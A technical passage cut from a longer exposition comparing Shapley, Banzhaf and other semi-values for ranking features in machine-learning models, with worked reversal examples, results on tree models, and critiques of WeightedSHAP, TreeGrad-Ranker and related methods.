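In some models this holds for every pair of features. One example is a logistic regression in which features are removed by setting them to a baseline. Each feature then adds a fixed amount to a sum, and the output is an increasing function of that sum. Replacing a feature with one that adds more raises the output, whichever other features are present. Every semi-value whose measure puts some weight strictly between $t=0$ and $t=1$ therefore ranks the features by the amounts they add, and so do the two extreme scores. The same argument covers a weighted vote, where replacing a small party with a larger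 one never turns a win into a loss, although parties of different sizes can get the same score. Karczmarz and colleagues cite a proof that the Shapley and Banzhaf indices give the same order in certain voting systems. This proof was one of their reasons for hypothesizing that the two values also give the same order for tree ensembles.

A negative average at one size does not guarantee a reversal. If the averages were 3, −1 and 3, the lead of $i$ at inclusion probability $t$ would be

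$$3(1-t)^2 - 2t(1-t) + 3t^2 = 3 - 8t + 8t^2$$

which is never below 1. All semi-values agree exactly when such a curve keeps one sign on the whole interval, because every semi-value averages the curve, and the weighted Banzhaf values are its heights.

The signs of the $D_s$ also limit how often the order can change as $t$ increases. Dividing the curve by $(1-t)^{n-2}$ turns it into a polynomial in the odds $t/(1-t)$, with coefficients $\binom{n-2}{s} D_s$. By Descartes' rule of signs, the curve crosses zero strictly between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ at most as many times as the list $D_0, \dots, D_{n-2}$ changes sign. If the list changes sign once, the curve crosses zero exactly once, so one feature ranks higher when $t$ is below some threshold and the other ranks higher when $t$ is above it.

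### The reversal in the four-feature example

For A and B, the list 3, −4, 3 changes sign twice. A's lead over B at inclusion probability $t$ is

$$3(1-t)^2 - 8t(1-t) + 3t^2 = 14t^2 - 14t + 3$$

A and B tie at $t \approx 0.311$ and $t \approx 0.689$, and B leads only between these points. B's largest lead is 0.5, at $t = 1/2$, while A leads by 3 at both ends of the interval. The Banzhaf value ranks B first because it uses only the midpoint. The Shapley value averages over all $t$, so A's large leads near the ends put A first.

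For any other semi-value, A's lead is 3 minus 14 times the average of $t(1-t)$ under its measure. If the measure has mean 1/2, this average is 1/4 minus the variance of $t$, so B leads when the variance is below 1/28, which means a standard deviation below 0.189. The uniform measure has a standard deviation of 0.289, so A leads. Beta(3, 3) has a standard deviation of exactly $1/\sqrt{28}$, so A and B tie.

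B can also fall behind C and D. Its lead over each of them is $12t - 13t^2$, which becomes negative above $t = 12/13$. The weighted Banzhaf values therefore produce three different orders:

| Inclusion probability $t$ | Order |
|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.311 | A, B, then C and D tied |
| between 0.311 and 0.689 | B, A, then C and D tied |
| between 0.689 and 0.923 | A, B, then C and D tied |
| between 0.923 and 1 | A, then C and D tied, B |

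In a four-feature game, the Shapley value orders any two features by the sign of $D_0 + D_1 + D_2$, and the Banzhaf value orders them by the sign of $D_0 + 2D_1 + D_2$. The two orders differ when $D_1$ has the opposite sign to $D_0 + D_2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}|D_0 + D_2| < |D_1| < |D_0 + D_2|$. In the example, $D_0 + D_2$ is 6 and $D_1$ is −4, so the orders differ. Both values would put A first if $D_1$ were −2, and B first if it were −7.

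### Joint conditions and alternatives

A common source of reversals is a condition that requires several features at once. A $k$-way AND, which raises the worth by 1 only when $k$ particular features are all present, is a unanimity game, so each of the $k$ features scores $t^{k-1}$ at inclusion probability $t$. Each feature's score is then $1/k$ under the Shapley value and $2^{1-k}$ under the Banzhaf value.

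In a $k$-way OR, any one of the $k$ features is enough to raise the worth by 1. A feature adds 1 only if none of the others has joined, so its score is $(1-t)^{k-1}$. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same as for the AND, because both measures are symmetric around 1/2.

Now add a separate feature that always contributes 0.1. By the dummy axiom, every semi-value gives it a score of 0.1. With $k = 5$, the scores are:

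| Semi-value | Each feature in the AND | Each feature in the OR | Separate feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $t = 0.2$ | 0.0016 | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1 |
| Shapley | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $t = 0.8$ | 0.41 | 0.0016 | 0.1 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

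The separate feature ranks below the five AND features under the Shapley value and above them under the Banzhaf value. Among the weighted Banzhaf values, the order changes at $t \approx 0.56$ for the AND and at $t \approx 0.44$ for the OR.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values rank a feature in a $k$-way AND and a separate feature in opposite orders whenever the separate feature's effect lies between $2^{1-k}$ and $1/k$. For $k = 2$ these bounds are equal, so the order never reverses. For $k = 3$ the range is 0.25 to 0.33, so a three-way AND plus a separate feature with effect 0.3 gives a reversal with only four features. For $k = 10$ the range is 0.002 to 0.1.

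The contrast is weaker when hiding a feature does not make the condition fail for certain. Take a tree with one leaf of value 1 and all other leaves at 0. The path to that leaf tests $k$ different features, and the input passes every test. At each test, a share $c$ of the training points at that node also passes. Under the path-dependent rule, each hidden feature multiplies the worth by $c$, so at inclusion probability $t$ each of the $k$ features scores

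$$(1-c)\,\big(t + (1-t)c\big)^{k-1}$$

With $c = 0$ and a worth that needs every feature, this is again $t^{k-1}$. The gap between the Shapley and Banzhaf values depends on both $c$ and $k$:

| Features on the path | Share passing each test | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.158 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.002 |

When a path is short and its tests are evenly balanced, a feature's two scores are close together, so another feature's score is unlikely to fall between them. The gap can be much larger when the path is long or its conditions are rarely met.

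### Duplicated columns

The score a semi-value gives to duplicate columns depends on the rule for removing features. Under the conditional rule, one copy of a column reveals all the others, so $k$ copies behave like an OR. A copy adds the original column's contribution only if no other copy is present, which has probability $(1-t)^{k-1}$. If a column has an additive effect of 1 and the data contain it five times, each copy scores 0.2 under the Shapley value and 0.0625 under the Banzhaf value. A separate feature with an effect of 0.1 again falls between these scores, so it ranks below the copies under the Shapley value and above them under the Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out gives every copy a score of 0 because the remaining copies provide the same information.

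Under the baseline and marginal rules, the scores depend on how the model uses the copies. If a linear model uses only one of them, that copy gets the full score and the others get 0. If it spreads the coefficient evenly over all five, each gets a fifth of the score. Every semi-value gives these same scores, so duplicates cause no reversal in either case.

Duplicates can also change the order under a single semi-value. Suppose the worths in the four-feature example come from the conditional rule, and someone adds an exact copy of A. The scores become:

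| | A and its copy, each | B | C and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2.10 | 3.43 | 2.18 |
| Banzhaf | 2.38 | 4.88 | 2.75 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $t = 0.2$ | 3.28 | 3.70 | 1.60 |

A had the highest Shapley value before it was copied, and now it ties with its copy for the lowest. A small $t$ keeps both copies above C and D because the two copies are rarely present together. Low scores for redundant columns may suit someone choosing which columns to keep, but may not suit someone explaining the prediction.

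### Why average scores can hide reversals

People often summarise a model by averaging the absolute score of each feature over a dataset. Karczmarz and colleagues prove that for some models these averages don't depend on the weights at all. Their theorem assumes that the features are binary, that every combination of values is equally common and that the model is monotone in each feature, so that switching the feature on either never lowers the output or never raises it. Under the marginal rule, every probabilistic value that uses the same coalition weights for all inputs then gives feature $i$ the average absolute score

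$$\frac12 \cdot \text{the average of } |f(x) - f(x^{\neg i})| \text{ over all inputs } x$$

where $x^{\neg i}$ is $x$ with the value of feature $i$ flipped.

To see why, suppose we fix an input $x$ and a coalition $S$. When $i$ joins $S$, the expected output stops averaging over both values of $i$ and uses only the value in $x$. The marginal contribution is therefore half the average effect of flipping $i$, taken over the inputs that agree with $x$ on $i$ and on the features in $S$. Because the model is monotone, all these effects have the same sign for a given value of $i$, so we can take absolute values before averaging. Averaging over all $x$ then counts every input equally often, whatever $S$ is, so every coalition gives the same average. Since the weights sum to 1, any weighted average over coalitions also has this value.

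The proof extends to independent binary features that are not balanced. If feature $i$ equals 1 in a share $c$ of the data, the factor 1/2 becomes $2c(1-c)$. The monotonicity assumption is harder to drop. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of $k$ balanced features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The expected output stays at 1/2 until all $k$ values are known, so each feature has an average absolute score of $1/(2k)$ under the Shapley value but $1/2^k$ under the Banzhaf value. With five features, these scores are 0.1 and 0.031.

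Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that two semi-values order the features the same way for a single prediction. Suppose a model outputs 1 if five balanced binary features are all 1, plus 0.34 if a sixth feature is 1. When all six features are 1, each of the first five scores 0.194 under the Shapley value and 0.158 under the Banzhaf value. The sixth scores 0.17 under both, so it ranks last under the Shapley value and first under the Banzhaf value. The absolute scores averaged over all 64 inputs are 0.031 for each of the first five features and 0.17 for the sixth, under every choice of weights.

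One tree can compute the five-feature condition, and a second tree with a single split can add the 0.34. The Shapley and Banzhaf values can therefore put a tree ensemble's features in different orders, even when both are computed exactly. This example doesn't show how often they disagree on real models.

### Rankings from real tree models

Karczmarz and colleagues trained two kinds of model on four tabular datasets. One was an ensemble of boosted trees, a sum of many trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The other was a single decision tree, which they allowed to grow much deeper in most cases. They used the path-dependent rule for both. For each prediction, they ranked the features by Shapley value and by Banzhaf value, then counted how many swaps of two features it takes to turn one ranking into the other. If a feature was missing from one of the two top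 lists, they added it at the end of that list. The average numbers of swaps are:

| Dataset | Columns | Boosted trees: depth limit | Top 3 | Top 10 | Single tree: depth limit | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | 6 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| NHANES health survey | 79 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 40 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 14 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 60 | 1.10 | 6.79 |
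| Flight delays | 647 | 10 | 0.23 | 3.08 | 100 | 0.84 | 6.39 |

For comparison, undoing a random shuffle takes 7.07 swaps on average for ten features and 1.17 for three. On the boosted models, the two rankings almost always had the same top three features in the same order. On the single tree for health insurance, the rankings agreed little better than chance.

The number of swaps is only a rough measure of disagreement. If the top feature drops to tenth place and the other nine each move up by one, restoring the order takes nine swaps, even though those nine features keep the same order among themselves. It takes only one swap if the first and tenth features trade places. A swap between two nearly tied features also counts as much as one between features with very different scores. Karczmarz and colleagues report that on the boosted models, the changes in order mostly affected features with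 similar scores.

The dividends help to explain why the Shapley and Banzhaf values rank features so similarly for shallow boosted trees. In a tree of depth 4, the path to any leaf tests at most four features, so no dividend involves more than four, even in a sum of hundreds of such trees. The two values differ only in how they weight the dividends of groups of three and four features. Among the boosted models, the two with depth 4 have the fewest swaps in the top ten, and the one with depth 10 has the most. But the depth-10 model's dataset also has by far the most columns, and Karczmarz and colleagues note that when a model uses many features, the individual scores get smaller and the rankings differ more. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of depth from that of the number of features.

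For the single trees, numerical error in the Shapley code may account for part of the disagreement. On one health-insurance prediction, two implementations of the Shapley value gave clearly different scores. Karczmarz and colleagues therefore hesitate to count these results against their hypothesis. Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values could also differ a lot on such trees. On the path with 20 features, for example, the Shapley value is more than 20 times the Banzhaf value. The figures Karczmarz and colleagues report for the deep trees don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the weights and how much from numerical error.

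The two values agreed much more closely on average absolute scores than on individual rankings. Plots of these averages looked identical for three of the four boosted models, and the order differed slightly for flight delays. For the single trees, the averages looked identical on NHANES, although individual top-ten rankings there differed by more than four swaps. On health insurance, the averages differed considerably. *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value* (Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of this work, concludes that the two values give "essentially the same average importance scores". *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* cites earlier work for the broader claim that Banzhaf and Shapley rankings are often similar in practice. For individual predictions, the 2021 table supports this claim for boosted trees,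 especially shallow ones, but not for deep single trees.

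## Whether other weights give better rankings

Two semi-values can rank the same features differently, and for a real prediction there is no known true ranking to check them against. Researchers instead test a ranking by adding features in ranked order and tracking how the model's output changes.

### How the tests score a ranking

For a given ranking, let $S_k^+$ be the $k$ features at the top and $S_k^-$ the $k$ features at the bottom. Three common tests are insertion, deletion and the area under the prediction recovery error curve (AUP):

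$$\text{Ins} = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} v(S_k^+)$$

$$\text{Del} = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} v(S_k^-)$$

$$\text{AUP} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big| v(N) - v(S_k^+) \big|$$

A good ranking has high insertion, low deletion and low AUP. A high output early on raises insertion, even if it exceeds the final prediction, whereas AUP increases equally for outputs the same distance above or below the final prediction. For AUP, Kwon and Zou rank features by the absolute value of their scores, so a feature that strongly lowers the prediction ranks near the top. For insertion and deletion, Li and colleagues keep the sign, so the same feature ranks at the bottom. If adding a feature never lowers the worth, these differences disappear and AUP equals $n\,(v(N) - \text{Ins})$.

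Inclusion curves show how well the model predicts the true labels of a test set from the top features alone, as features are added one at a time. Performance is measured by mean squared error or by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The term "inclusion AUC" is ambiguous, because *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* uses it for the sum of the worths $v(S_k^+)$, which is $n$ times insertion.

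All these tests use the model's output with some features hidden, so their results depend on the rule for removing features. The earlier model, for example, returns its first feature and ignores a second that agrees with it 90% of the time. Ranking the ignored feature first lowers the insertion score from 1 to 0.95 under the conditional rule, but to 0.5 under the baseline rule. Researchers usually use the same rule to compute the scores and to test them. A good result then means that the ranking suits the game, but it isn't evidence that they chose the right game.

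In the four-feature example, the tests favour the Shapley order:

| Order | Semi-value | Insertion | Deletion | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Shapley | 8.25 | 5 | 15 |
| B, A, C, D | Banzhaf | 7.5 | 5.75 | 18 |
| A, C, D, B | Leave-one-out | 7.5 | 7 | 18 |

None of the 24 possible orders does better than A, B, C, D on any of the three. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only one term in each sum. In insertion, that term compares the two features when everything ranked above them is present. In deletion, it compares them when everything ranked below them is present. With A and B at the top, those sets are the empty set and CD, and A is ahead by 3 with either, so A should come before B. B is ahead only when C alone or D alone is present, and neither test includes those cases. A semi-value, in contrast, averages over all possible sets of the other features.

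For one class of models, no other semi-value does better than the Shapley value on insertion or deletion. Suppose the worth is a sum over separate blocks of features, and the features within each block are interchangeable. Every semi-value then gives equal scores to the features in a block, so apart from ties between blocks, semi-values can differ only in how they order the blocks. Suppose one block has $k$ features and adds $a$ to the worth in total, and the next has $l$ features and adds $b$. Moving the first block ahead of the second makes $a$ available $l$ steps earlier and $b$ available $k$ steps later, which changes the insertion sum by $la - kb$. The first block should go ahead if $a/k > b/l$. By symmetry and efficiency, $a/k$ and $b/l$ are the Shapley values of each feature in the first and second blocks. Deletion leads to the same comparison.

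The five-way AND next to a separate feature worth 0.1 is a model of this kind. The Shapley order scores 0.35 on insertion and 0.27 on deletion, while the Banzhaf order scores 0.27 on insertion and 0.35 on deletion.

Other weights can give better rankings when features interact across blocks. In a modified version of the four-feature example, the worths are 3 for A, AC and AD; 10 for AB, BC, BD and BCD; 12 for ABC and ABD; 13 for ACD; 14 for ABCD; and 0 for all other coalitions. The Shapley value ranks B first and scores 9 on insertion and 6.75 on deletion. The weighted Banzhaf value with $t = 0.1$ ranks A first and does better on both tests, with a higher insertion score of 9.75 and a lower deletion score of 6. Whether other weights help is therefore an empirical question about the games that real models produce.

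### Choosing the weights by their test results

In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou made the first systematic case for other weights in feature attribution. They start with two normally distributed features with mean 0 and correlation 0.2 or 0.6, and the models $1.5x_1 + x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + x_2$. Using the conditional rule, they check whether the feature with the larger absolute Shapley value also ranks first under AUP. In all four combinations of correlation and model, the rankings disagree for a visible share of inputs, and the share grows with the correlation.

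With two features, however, ranking by absolute leave-one-out score always gives the best AUP. The error that remains when we know only feature 1 is $|v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})|$, which is the absolute leave-one-out score of feature 2. The feature with the smaller error therefore always has the larger absolute leave-one-out score. The example shows how often the Shapley value disagrees with leave-one-out and counts every disagreement as a mistake by the Shapley value.

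Some of these mistakes are debatable. Take the model $1.5x_1 + x_2$ at correlation 0.6 and the input $(-0.25, 1)$. The prediction is 0.625, and the average prediction is 0. The expected prediction is −0.525 given only the first feature and 1.9 given only the second. The errors are 1.15 and 1.275, so AUP ranks the first feature higher, even though the expected prediction from that feature is below average and the actual prediction is above average. The Shapley values are −0.9 and 1.525, which rank the second feature higher.

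A larger experiment uses a linear model with 100 features, each pair with the same correlation. Only the first 20 affect the outcome, with true coefficients falling from 1 to 0.81. Kwon and Zou fit the model to 10,000 examples and score 100 new ones. At correlation 0.6 they report the following means and standard errors:

| Score | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 ± 0.06 | 9.23 ± 0.02 |
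| Shapley | 1.65 ± 0.08 | 6.16 ± 0.04 |
| Learned weights | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 7.90 ± 0.11 |

The AUP values must be scaled somehow, perhaps averaged over the 100 steps, because the error after a single feature would already be about 7. The estimation errors have no stated unit, so only their order is informative.

Leave-one-out does well in this particular setting because it puts the 80 unused features at the bottom of the ranking. For a linear model under the conditional rule, a feature's leave-one-out score is its coefficient times the gap between its value and the value expected from the other 99 features, and the unused features have coefficients close to 0. Scoring each feature alone fails to separate used from unused features, because every feature carries information about all the others. On its own, a feature with coefficient 1 shifts the expected output by 11.26 times its value, and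 an unused feature shifts it by 10.86 times its value. The Shapley value gives weight to both kinds of comparison.

Leave-one-out is also the hardest to estimate, since the differences it measures are small. Kwon and Zou therefore look for a compromise between signal and error. Their method WeightedSHAP computes all the size-class averages once, tries a list of weightings, and keeps the one that does best on a test the user chooses, here AUP. The paper reports 13 weightings, but its appendix lists only 12: the solo score, leave-one-out and ten Beta Shapley values from Beta(16, 1) to Beta(1, 32), including the Shapley value. None concentrates its weight on middle sizes, so the experiments do not cover the Banzhaf value.

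The chosen weights can never have a higher AUP than the Shapley value, because the Shapley value is one of the candidates. Kwon and Zou present this as a guarantee, but it also means that a lower AUP alone is not evidence for the method. The size of the improvement could be evidence, but it is hard to interpret because the algorithm chooses the weights separately for each input, using the same AUP that Kwon and Zou later report. The standard errors imply that AUP varies by 0.6 to 0.8 from one input to the next. If twelve equally good scores varied independently by that much, picking the lowest for each input would lower the average by about 1. The real candidates resemble one another, so the effect must be smaller, but it could account for a good part of the drop from 1.49 to 0.77. A fairer comparison would choose the weights on some inputs and test them on others.

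The inclusion curves are better evidence, because WeightedSHAP isn't guaranteed to do better on the true labels. Kwon and Zou trained gradient-boosted trees on 11 real datasets and one synthetic one, and estimated the conditional expectations with a neural network. They tripled the number of features in each real dataset by adding columns that correlate with the original features but have no direct effect on the outcome. WeightedSHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer features than the Shapley value on most of the datasets, and did about as well on the rest. On the airfoil data, its mean squared error was 0.53 with 10 features, and the Shapley value's error never got that low. On the credit card fraud data, its AUC was 0.995 with 14 features, and the Shapley value's AUC stayed below that throughout.

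These two results are odd. Once all features are included, every ranking gives the same prediction, so the two curves must end at the same point. If the Shapley curve never reaches 0.53, the error with all 15 airfoil features is also above 0.53, so the subset predicts the labels better than the full set. That may be useful for selecting features, but an explanation should account for the model's prediction, including its mistakes. The padding may also favour weights on large coalitions, for the same reason as in the 100-feature model, although Kwon and Zou say the preprocessing does not affect their main result.

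They also tried other goals, such as removing the most important features first. No single score did well on both inclusion and exclusion, and they conclude that the right weights depend on what the user wants. They found that large coalitions can be the most informative for features, unlike for training examples.

### Fixed weights on decision trees

Li and colleagues compared ten semi-values without learning any weights. Nine were Beta Shapley values, ranging from Beta(16, 1) to Beta(1, 16) and again including the Shapley value, and the tenth was the Banzhaf value. They trained one decision tree on each of nine OpenML datasets, six for classification and three for regression. The datasets had 32 to 308 features, and tree depths ranged from 10 to 50. For each tree, they explained 200 randomly chosen test inputs under the path-dependent rule. For the classifiers, they explained both the probability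 of the predicted class and that of another random class.

The Beta setting that scored best on insertion often did not score best on deletion. This may be because insertion compares neighbouring features near the top of a ranking when few other features are present, while deletion compares them when many are. A small inclusion probability should therefore suit the top of the insertion ranking, and a large one the top of the deletion ranking. The reverse holds near the bottom, so neither end of the probability interval is necessarily best for a whole ranking.

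They also include three composite baselines that pick the best Beta setting for each input, one by insertion, one by deletion and one by the difference between the two. This gives the semi-values the same advantage that WeightedSHAP has over the Shapley value, so beating the composites is a harder test than beating a fixed setting.

Their own method, TreeGrad-Ranker, aims at both tests at once by looking for the set $S$ that maximises

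$$D(S) = \tfrac12\big[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\big]$$

The method works on the multilinear extension $V$, in which each feature has its own inclusion probability. All the probabilities start at 1/2. At each step, the method computes the slopes of $V$ at the current probabilities and at their complements, averages the two, and moves the probabilities in that direction, keeping them between 0 and 1. After 100 steps, a feature's score is the average of all its slopes. With one step, the score would be the Banzhaf value.

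The score is still an average of marginal contributions, but its weights depend on the game because the game affects the path the probabilities take. The score satisfies the dummy axiom and positivity but not linearity. Features that are interchangeable in the game get equal scores.

Li and colleagues report that, on single trees, this score is significantly better than the baselines on insertion and competitive on deletion. In their conclusion, they claim it beats the baselines on both, which goes further than their description of the results. They show the results as curves without a table of values, so the size of the improvement is hard to determine. The appendix adds curves for ensembles of five boosted trees, but Li and colleagues draw no conclusion from them. Models used in practice often have hundreds of trees, and these experiments don't test ensembles of that size.

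The method can also do badly. In the four-feature example, adding a feature never lowers the worth, so all slopes are positive and $D$ is largest for the set of all four features. With the step size of 5 used in the experiments, every inclusion probability jumps to 1 after the first step and stays there. Each slope is then the average of the solo and leave-one-out scores. The final scores are 3.51 for A, 0.55 for B and 1.02 each for C and D. The ranking is A, C, D, B, which is worse than the Shapley order on both insertion and deletion. Finding the best set is a different problem from ordering the features within it, and when the best set contains every feature, the objective gives no information about their order. In the trees used in the experiments, many features lower the output, so the search can find a best set that leaves some features out.

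### What no semi-value can detect

A semi-value condenses $2^n - 1$ worths into $n$ scores. Using many semi-values gives more information, but not much more, because all of them depend only on each feature's total dividend at each size. There are $n$ such totals for each size from 1 to $n-1$, and one for the full set, which all features share. Fried gives the resulting count as

$$n(n-1) + 1 = n^2 - n + 1$$

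With ten features, all semi-values together determine 91 numbers out of 1,023. With twenty, they determine 381 out of more than a million.

The missing information can matter for rankings. In one of Fried's games, a coalition of $s$ of the four features is worth $s^2$, except that AB and CD are worth 5 instead of 4, and AC and BD are worth 3. This is the change to the pairs that leaves every semi-value the same, so all four features get equal scores whatever the weights. But an order that starts with A and B has insertion 7.75, while one that starts with A and C has 7.25. Deletion has the same two values, but lower is better there, so the two tests favor different orders and no choice of weights can reveal the conflict.

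Fried also measures how much of a game semi-values can reflect. He splits the worths into a part that affects at least one semi-value and a part that affects none, then computes the first part's share of the sum of squares. With ten players, random games have an average share of 0.089, close to 91/1,023. Games from the classical literature, such as cost sharing, bankruptcy and weighted voting, have shares between 0.90 and 1.00, and a game that requires four particular players has a share of 0.59. The four-feature example used in the earlier calculations has a share of 0.993.

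Fried infers that semi-values did well in economics because economists studied unusually favourable games, and that feature attribution depends more on which features go together. This remains a conjecture, because he did not measure any game from a predictive model. His measure also depends on the coordinates. When he applies it to dividends instead of worths, its value for the random game rises to 0.64 and its value for the four-player requirement falls to 0.05. Real models are unlikely to resemble random games, since shallow trees have no dividends for large groups.

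Scores for groups of features recover some of the missing information. Adding scores for all pairs raises the count for ten features from 91 to 336, by Fried's formula. Recovering all of it requires scores for groups of up to half the features, here five.

### Whether linearity is to blame

Li and colleagues turn this loss of information into a formal argument against linear scores in their Proposition 1. Suppose someone sees only the scores and must decide whether $D(S_1)$ is larger than $D(S_2)$ for two given sets, where $D$ is the quantity their method maximises. Take the lowest probability of a correct answer over all games in which $D(S_1)$ is larger, and add the lowest probability over all games in which it is not. A coin toss gives a total of 1. According to the proposition, when there are more than three features, every linear score has two sets, not complements of each other, for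 which no decision rule gives a total above 1.

The proof uses two games with the same scores but opposite answers. With five features, one pair of games works for all semi-values. Both are built from a game in which a set's worth depends only on its size. In the first, the worths of ABE and CDE are raised by 1 and those of ACE and BDE are lowered by 1. In the second, the reverse is done. These changes leave every feature's total dividend at each size the same, so every semi-value gives the same scores in both games. But $D(\text{ABE})$ is larger than $D(\text{ACE})$ in the first game and smaller in the second.

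The proposition is correct, but it shows only that such pairs of sets exist, not how common they are, how much $D$ differs between them, or whether trained models produce such games. A score could be misleading about one pair of sets in a few contrived games and still give excellent rankings in practice.

Any score that varies continuously with the worths has the same weakness, even if it is not linear, although Li and colleagues attribute the unreliability to linearity. With four or more features, the games in which each set and its complement have opposite worths form a space of more than $n$ dimensions. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology then implies that for any continuous rule that returns $n$ scores, some non-zero game $U$ in this space has the same scores as its negative, $-U$. If one set has a larger $D$ than another under $U$, it has a smaller $D$ under $-U$. This argument covers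 TreeGrad-Ranker in its basic form, so it cannot avoid the loss of information. Its better insertion results must come from what it optimises.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* gives a more concrete objection to linearity. It constructs two four-player games for which the Shapley order has the highest possible insertion. In the sum of the two games, the Shapley order has the lowest insertion of all 24 orders. Its first three steps contribute −22 to the insertion sum, compared with 8 for the best order.

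This example came from a random search, and its worths jump around in a way that few models' would. In the summed game, player 3 alone is worth −8, player 4 alone is worth 3, players 1 and 3 together are worth 10, and players 1 and 4 together are worth −16. The example shows that linearity can be harmful, but not how often it is. A theorem in the same paper supports it with a more general result. With three or more players, the possible orders fall into at least two groups such that one can change any game, without changing its Shapley values, to move the best order into whichever group one likes.

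The paper's alternative starts from the least-squares fit whose slopes are the Banzhaf values. Its scores are the slopes of the best fit under other measures of error:

$$\min_{b,\,x} \; \Big( \sum_{S \subseteq N} \Big| v(S) - b - \sum_{i \in S} x_i \Big|^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$ this gives the Banzhaf value again, which is linear. As $p$ grows, the fit gives more weight to the coalitions with the largest errors, and in the limit it minimises the single largest error. If several fits are equally good, the method takes the one with the smallest sum of squared scores. The resulting class of scores drops only the requirements of linearity and efficiency. It excludes $p = 1$, because adding a column that contributes a constant amount can then change the other scores.

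All these scores count each coalition equally in the fit, as the Banzhaf value does. They change how errors of different sizes compare, rather than the weights on coalition sizes. The paper reports that these scores show potential on insertion in its experiments, compared with variants of the Shapley value that give up only efficiency. However, one can no longer score the trees of an ensemble separately and add the results.

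### Changing the game instead of the weights

A more basic objection is that changing the weights cannot fix a ranking if the game measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model assigns a rating from two yes-or-no features. If the first feature is 1, the rating is always 1. If the first is 0, the rating is 2 when the second is 1 and 0 when the second is 0. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the rating of 1, so changing the second would have no effect.

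With balanced, independent features, the marginal rule gives a worth of 1 to the empty set, 1 to the first feature, 1.5 to the second and 1 to both. For a measure with mean $m$, the first feature scores $-m/2$ and the second $(1-m)/2$, so every semi-value ranks the second feature higher even though it is irrelevant. This order also does better on insertion, scoring 1.25 compared with 1 for the reverse. The reverse order does better on AUP, because the first feature alone recovers the prediction exactly. Ranking by absolute value puts the first feature ahead only if $m$ is above 1/2, and ties the two under the Shapley and Banzhaf values, where $m = 1/2$.

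Logical explanations instead identify which features are enough to guarantee the prediction. A set of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with the given one on these features gets the same class. We can define a game by giving each sufficient set a worth of 1 and every other set a worth of 0, and then compute Shapley or Banzhaf values as before. In the example, the first feature alone is sufficient and the second adds nothing to any set. By the dummy axiom, every semi-value therefore gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second 0.

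This fixes the example without changing the weights, but whether it is better in general depends on the purpose. Someone who asks what pushes a rating up may want to know that a 1 in the second feature raises the expected rating when the first is unknown. The logical game ignores such tendencies. A set that fixes the class for all but one very unlikely combination of the other features has the same worth as the empty set. In a model with many features, the sufficient sets may be so large that the game resembles a joint condition on dozens of features, for which Shapley and Banzhaf values differ enormously in size. Checking that a set is sufficient also requires showing that no combination of the hidden features changes the class, whereas an average can be estimated from a sample.

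These games are the voting games of the older literature, so the information limit applies to them too. Fried enumerated all 7,579 such games with five players, excluding those in which every coalition wins or none does. A third of them, 2,524, have the same scores under every semi-value as at least one other game with different winning coalitions. None of these is a weighted voting game. So for some classifiers, even knowing every semi-value of the logical game would not be enough to determine which sets of features guarantee the prediction.

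## How errors in the model evaluations affect the order

So far we have compared the values assuming that we know every worth $v(S)$ exactly. If a program has to estimate the worths, two runs on the same prediction can rank the features differently. One of the main arguments for the Banzhaf value is that it weights all coalitions equally, so no single evaluation has much influence.

### Where the errors come from

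If the model is fixed and deterministic, the baseline and path-dependent rules give exact worths, so a second run gives the same numbers apart from rounding.

Programs that use the marginal rule usually average over only a sample of the data. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024), for example, averages over 50 baseline points for neural networks. The sampling error shrinks as the coalition includes more features, and it is zero for the full coalition. If the program draws new points for every coalition, the errors are independent. If it uses the same 50 points throughout, the errors are correlated, and the evaluations are exact for the game in which those 50 points are the whole dataset.

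For the conditional rule, Kwon and Zou trained a neural network to predict the model's output from the visible features. Such a surrogate has systematic errors that repeating the calculation doesn't reveal, because it returns the same wrong worth each time. Other methods train a separate model on each subset of features, and their worths vary from run to run because the starting weights are random.

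The model's output can also be random, as it usually is for a language model. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) computes Shapley values for parts of a prompt. The worth of a coalition is the similarity between the answers to the shortened prompt and the full one. If the program queries the model again whenever a coalition recurs, the scores may not add up to the required total. Storing one answer per coalition restores efficiency because the stored answers form a single game, but each answer still contains random error.

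### The safety margin

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, ask how large the errors in $v$ must be before they can reverse the order of two players. They measure the size of the errors by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all $2^n$ coalitions.

A tiny disturbance can reverse a near tie under any semi-value, so they consider only pairs that are clearly separated. As before, let $D_s$ be the average change in worth when $i$ replaces $j$ in a coalition with $s$ other features. The pair is $\tau$-distinguishable if $D_s \ge \tau$ for every $s$ from 0 to $n-2$. The safety margin is the length of the shortest disturbance that makes $i$ lose its lead, over all such pairs and games:

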